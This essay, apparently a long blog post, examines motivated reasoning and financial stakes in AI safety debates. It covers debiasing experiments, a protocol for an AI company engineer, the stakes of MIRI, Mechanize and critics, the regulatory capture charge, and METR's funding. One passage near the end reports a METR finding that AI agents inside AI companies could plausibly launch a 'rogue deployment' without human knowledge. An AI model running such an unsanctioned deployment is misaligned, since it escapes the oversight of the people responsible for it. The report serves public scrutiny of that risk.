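Psychologists disagree about what causes this blind spot. Mandel and colleagues found only weak support for the usual explanation, that people judge themselves by introspection but others by behaviour. Their participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves, and differences in reliance on introspection explained only about 1 percent of the variation in blind spots. Mandel and colleagues favour the explanation that participants report a bias in the average person because researchers have told them that people in general show it, while they have no such information about themselves.

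If that is right, these experiments exaggerate how blind people are to bias in ordinary life. Introspection would still not be a good test for the engineer, because a person can have an accurate idea of how biased people are on average but be unable to tell whether she is biased about a particular question.

### How much passing is worth

Suppose 90 percent of unbiased employees conclude that they would think the same if someone else paid them, but so do 80 percent of biased employees. These rates are invented. If the engineer starts with even odds that she is unbiased, passing the test raises the chance only to

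0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 percent

She would learn more from failing, because it would lower the chance to 33 percent. Repeating the test every month would add almost nothing, since whatever let her pass the first time would probably let her pass again.

A check that only 40 percent of biased people could pass would be much more useful. Passing would raise the chance that she is unbiased from 50 to 69 percent, and failing would lower it to 14 percent.

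A check is harder to pass when someone else judges the result. Quillette lists one such check among Galef's tests, the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan suggested. The engineer would explain the critics' view of her company and would pass if readers couldn't tell her from a real critic, so feeling that she had been fair wouldn't be enough. But she might state the critics' argument perfectly and still give it too little weight.

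### What has worked in experiments

Some thought experiments do change people's judgments. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty descriptions of two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. They told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. These participants still thought the study supporting their side was better and became more convinced of their view, much like people who received no instruction. Other participants were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and they showed neither effect.

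This strongly supports Galef's selective skeptic test, and gives reason to think that a biased person would find it harder to pass a test that asks her to reassess one report at a time than one that asks her to imagine another career. But the researchers chose both studies and reminded people to ask the question, whereas the engineer chooses her own reading and is most likely to forget the question when she likes a report. Participants' opinions about the death penalty also had no connection with their income.

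Babcock and colleagues studied students who did have money at stake, as plaintiffs and defendants in the mock lawsuit. Warning them about the bias did not reduce the gap between the two sides' predictions. The students seem to have expected bias in their opponents but not in themselves. In another version, students read about the bias and then listed the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap fell by more than three-quarters, to about $4,700, and 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with more than a third before.

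An employee who has only read about motivated reasoning should therefore not assume she is safe from it. Listing the weaknesses in the case for her company takes little effort, and there is better evidence that it helps. She should still be careful about relying on that evidence, because it comes from one experiment with 49 pairs. The students also had a file of facts on both sides, whereas she can list only the weaknesses she knows about.

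Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020), in *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?*, asked whether people would choose to protect their own judgment. Some of their 8,923 participants acted as advisors and recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60 percent chance of paying the client $2. Product B's chance was either 80 or 40 percent, and the advisors saw the result of one random draw from it as a clue to which chance it had. They also learned which product would earn them a 15-cent commission.

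As in *Bribing the Self*, the order mattered. When the clue favoured one product and the commission the other, 79 percent of advisors who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the clue first. Showing advisors both at once had much the same effect as showing them the commission first. This suggests that an employee who knows what she stands to gain may struggle to be fair, even when she tries.

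The researchers then let advisors choose the order. When the choice was free, 55 percent of finance and legal professionals and 45 percent of a general online sample chose to see the clue first. When seeing the clue first cost a third of the commission, 30 percent of advisors still paid for it. But when seeing the commission first cost the same amount, 41 percent paid for that. Some of them may have been curious, but many people evidently don't want the protection of seeing the clue first.

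Wanting to see the clue first seems to have helped mainly when advisors actually saw it first. The researchers gave advisors the order they had chosen only 75 percent of the time. Among advisors who got their choice, those who had asked for the clue first were 19 to 20 percentage points less likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who had asked for the commission first. There was no such gap among advisors who got the opposite order. Most advisors who saw the clue first still recommended the product that paid them when the clue and the commission conflicted, though a few of them may just have preferred the product with known odds.

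The engineer can't forget who employs her, but she can sometimes delay finding out whether a piece of evidence favors her company. When a new study compares the companies' safety testing, a colleague could hide the names and results while she judges the methods. She would write down how much weight the study deserves before seeing how her own company did. This won't undo the effect of what she has already read, and she may still guess which company is hers.

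### Telling people about the stake

If an employee owns shares, her friend needs to know so that he can discount what she says. But telling him may not solve the problem. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can also make advice worse.

In one experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisors who could examine the jar more closely sent them suggestions, and some of these advisors earned more if the estimates were too high. Those advisors suggested about $20 on average when the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The estimators allowed for the conflict of interest, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than if they hadn't known about it.

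Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may have felt free to exaggerate once the other person had been warned. They may also have raised their suggestions because they expected the other person to discount them. An engineer who sincerely believes in her company isn't planning to exaggerate, so the result applies less directly to her. But she could make a similar mistake if she felt that mentioning her shares had corrected her bias. She can reduce this risk by writing down her judgment and its weaknesses before she tells anyone about the shares.

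### A protocol for the engineer

She can combine the more promising of these ideas into a procedure. No experiment has tested the whole procedure, and each part has weaknesses.

In January she writes down what would make her leave. A good condition is "if the company releases a major model after less testing than it has publicly promised". "If the company stops taking safety seriously" is too vague, because she would have to interpret it at the moment when she had the most to lose by leaving. "If the company knowingly releases a model that kills thousands" is clear, but even a harmful company would be very unlikely to do that in a given year.

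Suppose a harmful company would break such a promise in half of all years and a good one in a tenth of them. After a year without a breach, an engineer who started with even odds can be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64 percent, confident that her company is good. If she had chosen a condition that a harmful company would meet in only 1 percent of years and a good one never would, a year in which it wasn't met would leave her at about 50 percent.

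Next to the condition, she writes what she would do if it came true: where she would apply for work, how long her savings would last and what she would tell her team. Galef says that people feel less urge to deny an unwelcome conclusion once they have a concrete plan for acting on it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Galef noticed this after spending a week justifying inconsiderate behaviour towards a friend. Once she had worked out how to apologize, she could see that she should apologize. This is only an anecdote, but the plan is useful anyway because it makes leaving easier.

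The engineer still has a stake when she chooses her conditions, so she may pick ones she doesn't expect to be met. The company could also get worse in a way she hadn't thought of, or break its promise without her finding out. And nobody can make her keep her word. Sometimes she would be right to break it, for example if the shorter test turned out to be better. She should therefore agree in advance not to decide by herself whether an exception is justified.

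That requires a judge with no stake in the answer, perhaps a retired safety engineer from another industry, which rules out colleagues, rivals' employees and well-known critics. She names him in January, so that she can't later ask five people and listen to the one who agrees with her. She gives him the case for her company and her list of its weaknesses, and asks a critic to add whatever she has left out. If she pays him, the fee is the same whatever he concludes. He tells her how confident he is before she tells him what she thinks.

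Suppose he says 60 percent and she wrote down 80. If she knows things she isn't allowed to share, she can ask how his estimate would change if, hypothetically, a company had postponed a launch after a bad test. If he says it would rise to 65 percent, the postponed launch accounts for only 5 of the 20 points between them. She doesn't have to adopt his number, since he may know little about AI or have misjudged the evidence. He may also want to please her if they are friends, and the file still consists largely of what she and one critic happened to know. Unlike the imaginary lecturer, though, he can give an answer she didn't expect.

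Finally, she makes some forecasts with dates. She might give an 80 percent chance that her company will publish its next safety report before the model's release, and a 70 percent chance that its closest rival will release a comparable model within three months. She sends them to the judge, who checks them when the dates arrive.

One wrong forecast would mean little, but a series could reveal a bias. Suppose she gives an 80 percent chance to each of ten unrelated events that would reflect well on her company, and only five of them happen. If her forecasts were well calibrated, five or fewer would happen only about 3 percent of the time. Google's employees were nearly as overoptimistic about finishing their projects on time, so an error of this size would not be unusual.

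She might choose events that are nearly certain, so the judge should choose some of the events. The results will arrive slowly, perhaps after several more years of vesting. Even an excellent record would test only part of her belief, because no forecast can test what the rival would have done without her company.

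## Applying the same test to critics and rivals

When the engineer chose someone to judge her case, she ruled out well-known critics of AI companies because they have stakes too. A campaigner who decided AI was fairly safe might lose her donors, her audience and many of her friends. An investor who came to think AI was likely to kill people might have to give up a fortune. If the engineer's friend discounts her opinion because of her shares, he should ask the same questions about everyone else he listens to.

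### Salaries at MIRI and possible fortunes at Mechanize

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Mechanize is a start-up whose founders openly want AI to advance faster. When the founders published an essay attacking the arguments of MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one reader suspected motivated reasoning because the founders stood to gain so much. Another reader applied the same reasoning to MIRI, which pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and might lose its donations if they announced that the danger was small. This reader wanted to show how easily people make the accusation against only one side, not to claim that money had shaped anyone's views.

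A person's financial stake in a belief is the income they would lose by changing their mind, so salary alone is a poor measure of it. Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, and his defenders say he could earn more by going back. If so, his salary gives him no financial reason to fear AI. People disagreed about whether anyone else would pay Yudkowsky $600,000. Changing his mind would cost him $100,000 a year if he could earn $500,000 elsewhere, or $450,000 a year if he could earn only $150,000. One of his defenders thought a Mechanize founder would probably become a billionaire if the company succeeded. Even a 2 percent chance of $1 billion is worth $20 million on average, which is more than Yudkowsky would lose in 40 years at $450,000 a year.

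Yudkowsky said that a donor had also given him cryptocurrency, which he can keep whatever he concludes, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also said that he had changed MIRI's mission twice without losing his job. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for an attempt to build advanced AI quickly, that making it safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he decided that technical safety work would not be finished in time, and turned to warning the public. The change in 2001 is good evidence that he would risk a donor's support. But both times he became more worried about AI, so his record doesn't show what would happen if he became less worried.

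One of Mechanize's founders agreed that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky did, and called the claim that money had influenced Yudkowsky very weak. His view deserves some weight because he is Yudkowsky's opponent. He defended himself by saying he had argued against AI risk in hundreds of posts and comments since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. A reader replied that this was better evidence that he wasn't lying than that he wasn't deceiving himself. But the old posts do count against the charge that he deceived himself for money, though they can't show whether he could still change his mind.

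One critic says Yudkowsky's main views date from about 2005 and haven't changed in response to the success of modern AI. If so, he didn't adopt them for his present salary, but he is now famous for them, and that may make them harder to abandon.

MIRI and Mechanize also both depend on people believing that AI matters enormously. Someone who decided that AI was an ordinary technology would have little to offer MIRI's donors or Mechanize's investors. So when people at both organisations say that AI will transform the world, their agreement is less independent than their quarrel suggests.

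### A critic who declined to invest

Another critic says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. He didn't want to imply that starting another AI company was good for safety, or that its leaders would be careful enough. By May 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Even if Anthropic's later share sales had halved an early investor's stake, $100,000 invested in that round would have grown to about $48 million.

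His refusal is evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence than the $48 million suggests, because nobody could have known how well the company would do. When someone asked for proof that safety had been his reason, the earliest record he could point to was a comment from 2023, some time after the decision.

The engineer, by contrast, would lose her unvested shares if she resigned today. The critic wouldn't recover his missed fortune by changing his mind, or lose any more money. But he would have to accept that he gave up that fortune to avoid helping a company that did good, which could be very painful. Both therefore have self-respect at stake, but only the engineer also has money at stake. This is a reason to discount her opinion more than his, though she knows far more about what happens inside her company.

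Another commenter thought the critic could have invested and still criticized Anthropic publicly. Someone else replied that an investor who did this would risk being left out of later funding rounds, would lower the value of his own shares, and would face pressure from people who wanted him on Anthropic's side. If that's right, the critic protected his judgment by not investing, much as an employee can by selling her shares.

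### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns the rules or officials meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

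Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it could easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

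Both men could be partly right. Suppose a law requires audits costing $20 million a year but exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A small start-up would pay nothing. Anthropic, with revenue running at about $65 billion a year that August, would pay 0.03 percent of its revenue, while a challenger that had just reached $500 million would pay 4 percent. The law would spare start-ups, as Amodei says, but it would burden companies beginning to catch up with Anthropic the most. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column, similarly argues that big companies can easily absorb the cost of audits. It adds that legal liability would cost Anthropic more, and that Amodei's September essay about slowing down does not mention product liability.

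A rule can help Anthropic and still be good for the public. Kahn points out that large restaurant chains can probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants can, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its residents are better off with the rules.

After Amodei's essay, Sacks told him and Altman to slow down without waiting for the government, since their two companies lead the field. If they didn't, he wrote in a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Asking companies to act on their own warnings is reasonable, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. But Sacks also said that slowing down would be good business, because the companies could face lawsuits and their customers want predictable products.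 If he is right, slowing down would do little to prove that they care about the public. And a company might refuse to slow down for reasons other than regulatory capture, such as fear that competitors would overtake it.

Altman's support for Amodei's proposal isn't clearly against his own interest, because two leading companies that slow down together could save billions of dollars in training costs. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* (2026) mentions these savings, but also the risk that rivals would narrow Anthropic's lead.

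Sacks may also have a stake in AI rules. As a venture capitalist, he could gain or lose from them depending on what he owns, and he worked for a president who opposes stronger rules. Neither fact weakens his argument that the two leading companies could slow down without permission, because anyone can assess it without trusting him.

### Whether warnings of extinction are marketing

Some critics go further and say that the companies' warnings of extinction are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. If such warnings were good for business, we would expect most companies that sell AI to give them.

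By late 2024, Elon Musk was the only current head of one of the largest technology companies who had explicitly said that AI could cause extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he wasn't worried about AI matching human abilities, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, said he had never worried about the technology. Nadella, Zuckerberg and Huang had a stake in thinking the danger was small, so their reassurances deserve the same suspicion as other people's warnings.

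Investors have also complained that the warnings hurt business. Kahn reports that Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which has fed opposition to new data centres. Anthropic could still gain if fear hurt its competitors more, so Baker's complaint is stronger evidence against the charge that the warnings are marketing than against the charge that they are an attempt at regulatory capture.

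Altman's record fits more than one explanation. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. As the company grew, he began to downplay the danger, and in 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He may have been sincere in 2015 and then changed his mind, or responded to pressure from investors. One commenter thinks he may have used fear to win early support and stopped once it was no longer profitable.

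*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both softened their warnings about lost jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. This suggests that they didn't expect alarming predictions to attract investors, although a warning about unemployment is less flattering to a company than one about superintelligence. Amodei then called for slower development only weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale, which is hard to explain as an attempt to reassure investors. In Asianet Newsable's view, the debate made the sale more uncertain.

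The evidence therefore counts against the warnings being only marketing, though Anthropic plausibly still attracts some customers and recruits by seeming more worried than its rivals. Even an insincere warning could be true, and people outside the companies give the same warning. They include Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered methods behind modern AI and didn't join a big technology company.

### Safety groups whose donors own AI shares

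Some people who fund AI safety work also own part of an AI company. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, hold Anthropic shares through a foundation. Protos reports that the holding could be as much as 0.8 percent of the company, worth more than $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, but he could still want them to rise so the foundation has more to give away. Employees who have pledged shares to charity might want this for the same reason.

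Critics say that donors like these compromise METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR says that it has never taken money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier AI company employees, although it uses free access to the companies' models. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in an earlier appeal that it was then open to donations from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding.

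METR does accept money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which, according to Townhall, directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. A widely shared post also claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares indirectly help fund METR, but Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz's foundation isn't on METR's published list of donors, though the list is incomplete.

Epoch AI has similar links. It tracks the progress of AI, so people on every side rely on its figures. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million received in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose founding partner is Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the Anthropic shares did not literally go to his organisation.

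A METR researcher has a financial stake in keeping her donors, not in Anthropic's share price. A donor who owns Anthropic shares and also fears AI might want a reassuring report because it would help the company, or an alarming one because it would help the cause of AI safety. Some critics think METR goes easy on Anthropic, and others think its donors pay for alarming findings. They could both be right if METR exaggerated the danger from AI in general but treated Anthropic better than its rivals.

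Social ties may be a bigger problem than money. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. METR's donation rules can't solve this, but METR could bar staff from assessing companies where they have close friends.

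A funding link also explains nothing if it would fit opposite views. Townhall points out that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and criticized it, took a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, which Moskovitz funds. A critic could say the scholarship made Coxon fear AI, but could also have used it to explain his views if he had stayed at Anthropic and praised it.

### The objection that everyone is biased

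Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that telling someone "you only believe that because you're biased" is usually useless, because people can find a bias to explain any opinion. For example, critics could accuse him of a conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of a liberal one because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area.

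He adds that people mostly notice bias against their own side. In one experiment, supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which was meant to be neutral, and each group thought it favoured the other.

It can also be unclear whose opinion to discount. If a teacher and a plumber debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more to lose but probably knows more about teaching. People can cite whichever fact helps their side. Pointing out a bias also rarely tells anyone something new. An AI company employee already knows that she owns shares, and if her belief still seems right to her, she may not know what to do with the accusation.

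The dispute over MIRI and Mechanize supports Alexander's complaint. One participant regretted that only one comment had addressed the substance of the founders' essay, while many were about money and bias.

Alexander makes exceptions when the information is surprising, when someone can measure the bias, or when a less biased source is available. He also accepts arguments from bias in private between people who trust each other, and thinks people should always look for their own biases. His objection therefore hardly applies to the engineer's doubts about herself or a private talk with her friend, but it applies much more to strangers who say on social media that her opinion is paid for.

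The philosopher Daniel Williams, who also studies how social rewards shape belief, gives the best general reply in Persuasion's *The "Everyone Is Biased" Bias*. He agrees that everyone is biased but says some people and institutions are much more biased than others. Ignoring these differences lets the worst offenders off too easily, and people who worry too much about bias may become afraid to take any position.

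Being fair to both sides therefore means asking everyone the same questions, even if the answers justify different discounts.

| Who is speaking | What they could lose by changing their mind | What else they could do | What they could say against their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with unvested shares | Shares, friends, self-respect | Work for a rival, unless she objects to the whole industry | Her company does harm |
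| Head of a nonprofit that warns of extinction | Donors and reputation | Other writing or research, perhaps for less money | The danger is small |
| Founder of a start-up that speeds up AI | A possible fortune | Use the same skills on AI safety | AI should slow down |
| Critic who declined to invest | Mainly self-respect and reputation | Keep his present work | Anthropic does good |
| Investor in a rival company | Value of the shares | Sell them | The rival is more dangerous than Anthropic |

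Money is the easiest of these stakes to measure, but a stake ten times as large needn't produce ten times as much bias. The tournament debaters' opinions shifted even though almost no money was at stake. The friend can reasonably be more suspicious of someone who might lose millions than of someone who might lose a few thousand dollars, but not in exact proportion. He also has to avoid choosing questions because they embarrass his opponents. One way is to write the questions down and answer them first for someone he agrees with.

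### What both sides leave for others to check

Suppose the friend hears an employee praise her company and a critic condemn it. In the simple model of endorsements, if there is a 90 percent chance that the employee's stake determines what she says and a 50 percent chance that the critic's does, the friend's confidence that the company is net positive should fall from 50 to about 42 percent. If both chances are 90 percent, the two opinions cancel out and his confidence stays at 50 percent. He has learned almost nothing from hearing their conclusions, which is different from learning that the truth lies halfway between them.

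The friend can still learn from their arguments and from public records. If Sacks and Amodei disagree about whether a bill protects Anthropic, he can check whom the bill exempts and estimate what compliance would cost everyone else. He can look up what Mechanize's founder wrote in 2023. He can read the book by Yudkowsky and Soares to see whether its predictions are as hard to test as critics say.

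Amodei has suggested a test that doesn't require trusting him. According to Ma, he said the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, and that actually curing cancer would win more trust than advertising that AI will. Outsiders could confirm a cure, though they would still have to work out how much AI contributed to it and whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

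METR's findings can help in a similar way. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. None of the four companies would welcome that conclusion, which is some evidence that METR isn't simply trying to please them. It is weaker evidence that METR doesn't exaggerate danger, and outsiders who can't use the same models can't repeat the work.

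Independent researchers could settle more of the dispute if they could run the same tests. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic's offices, but the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests and expert evaluators matter in addition to access. If a second group with different donors and no friends at Anthropic ran METR's tests and got the same results, the friend would have much less reason to care who pays METR, though he would still have to trust Anthropic about any findings it had removed.
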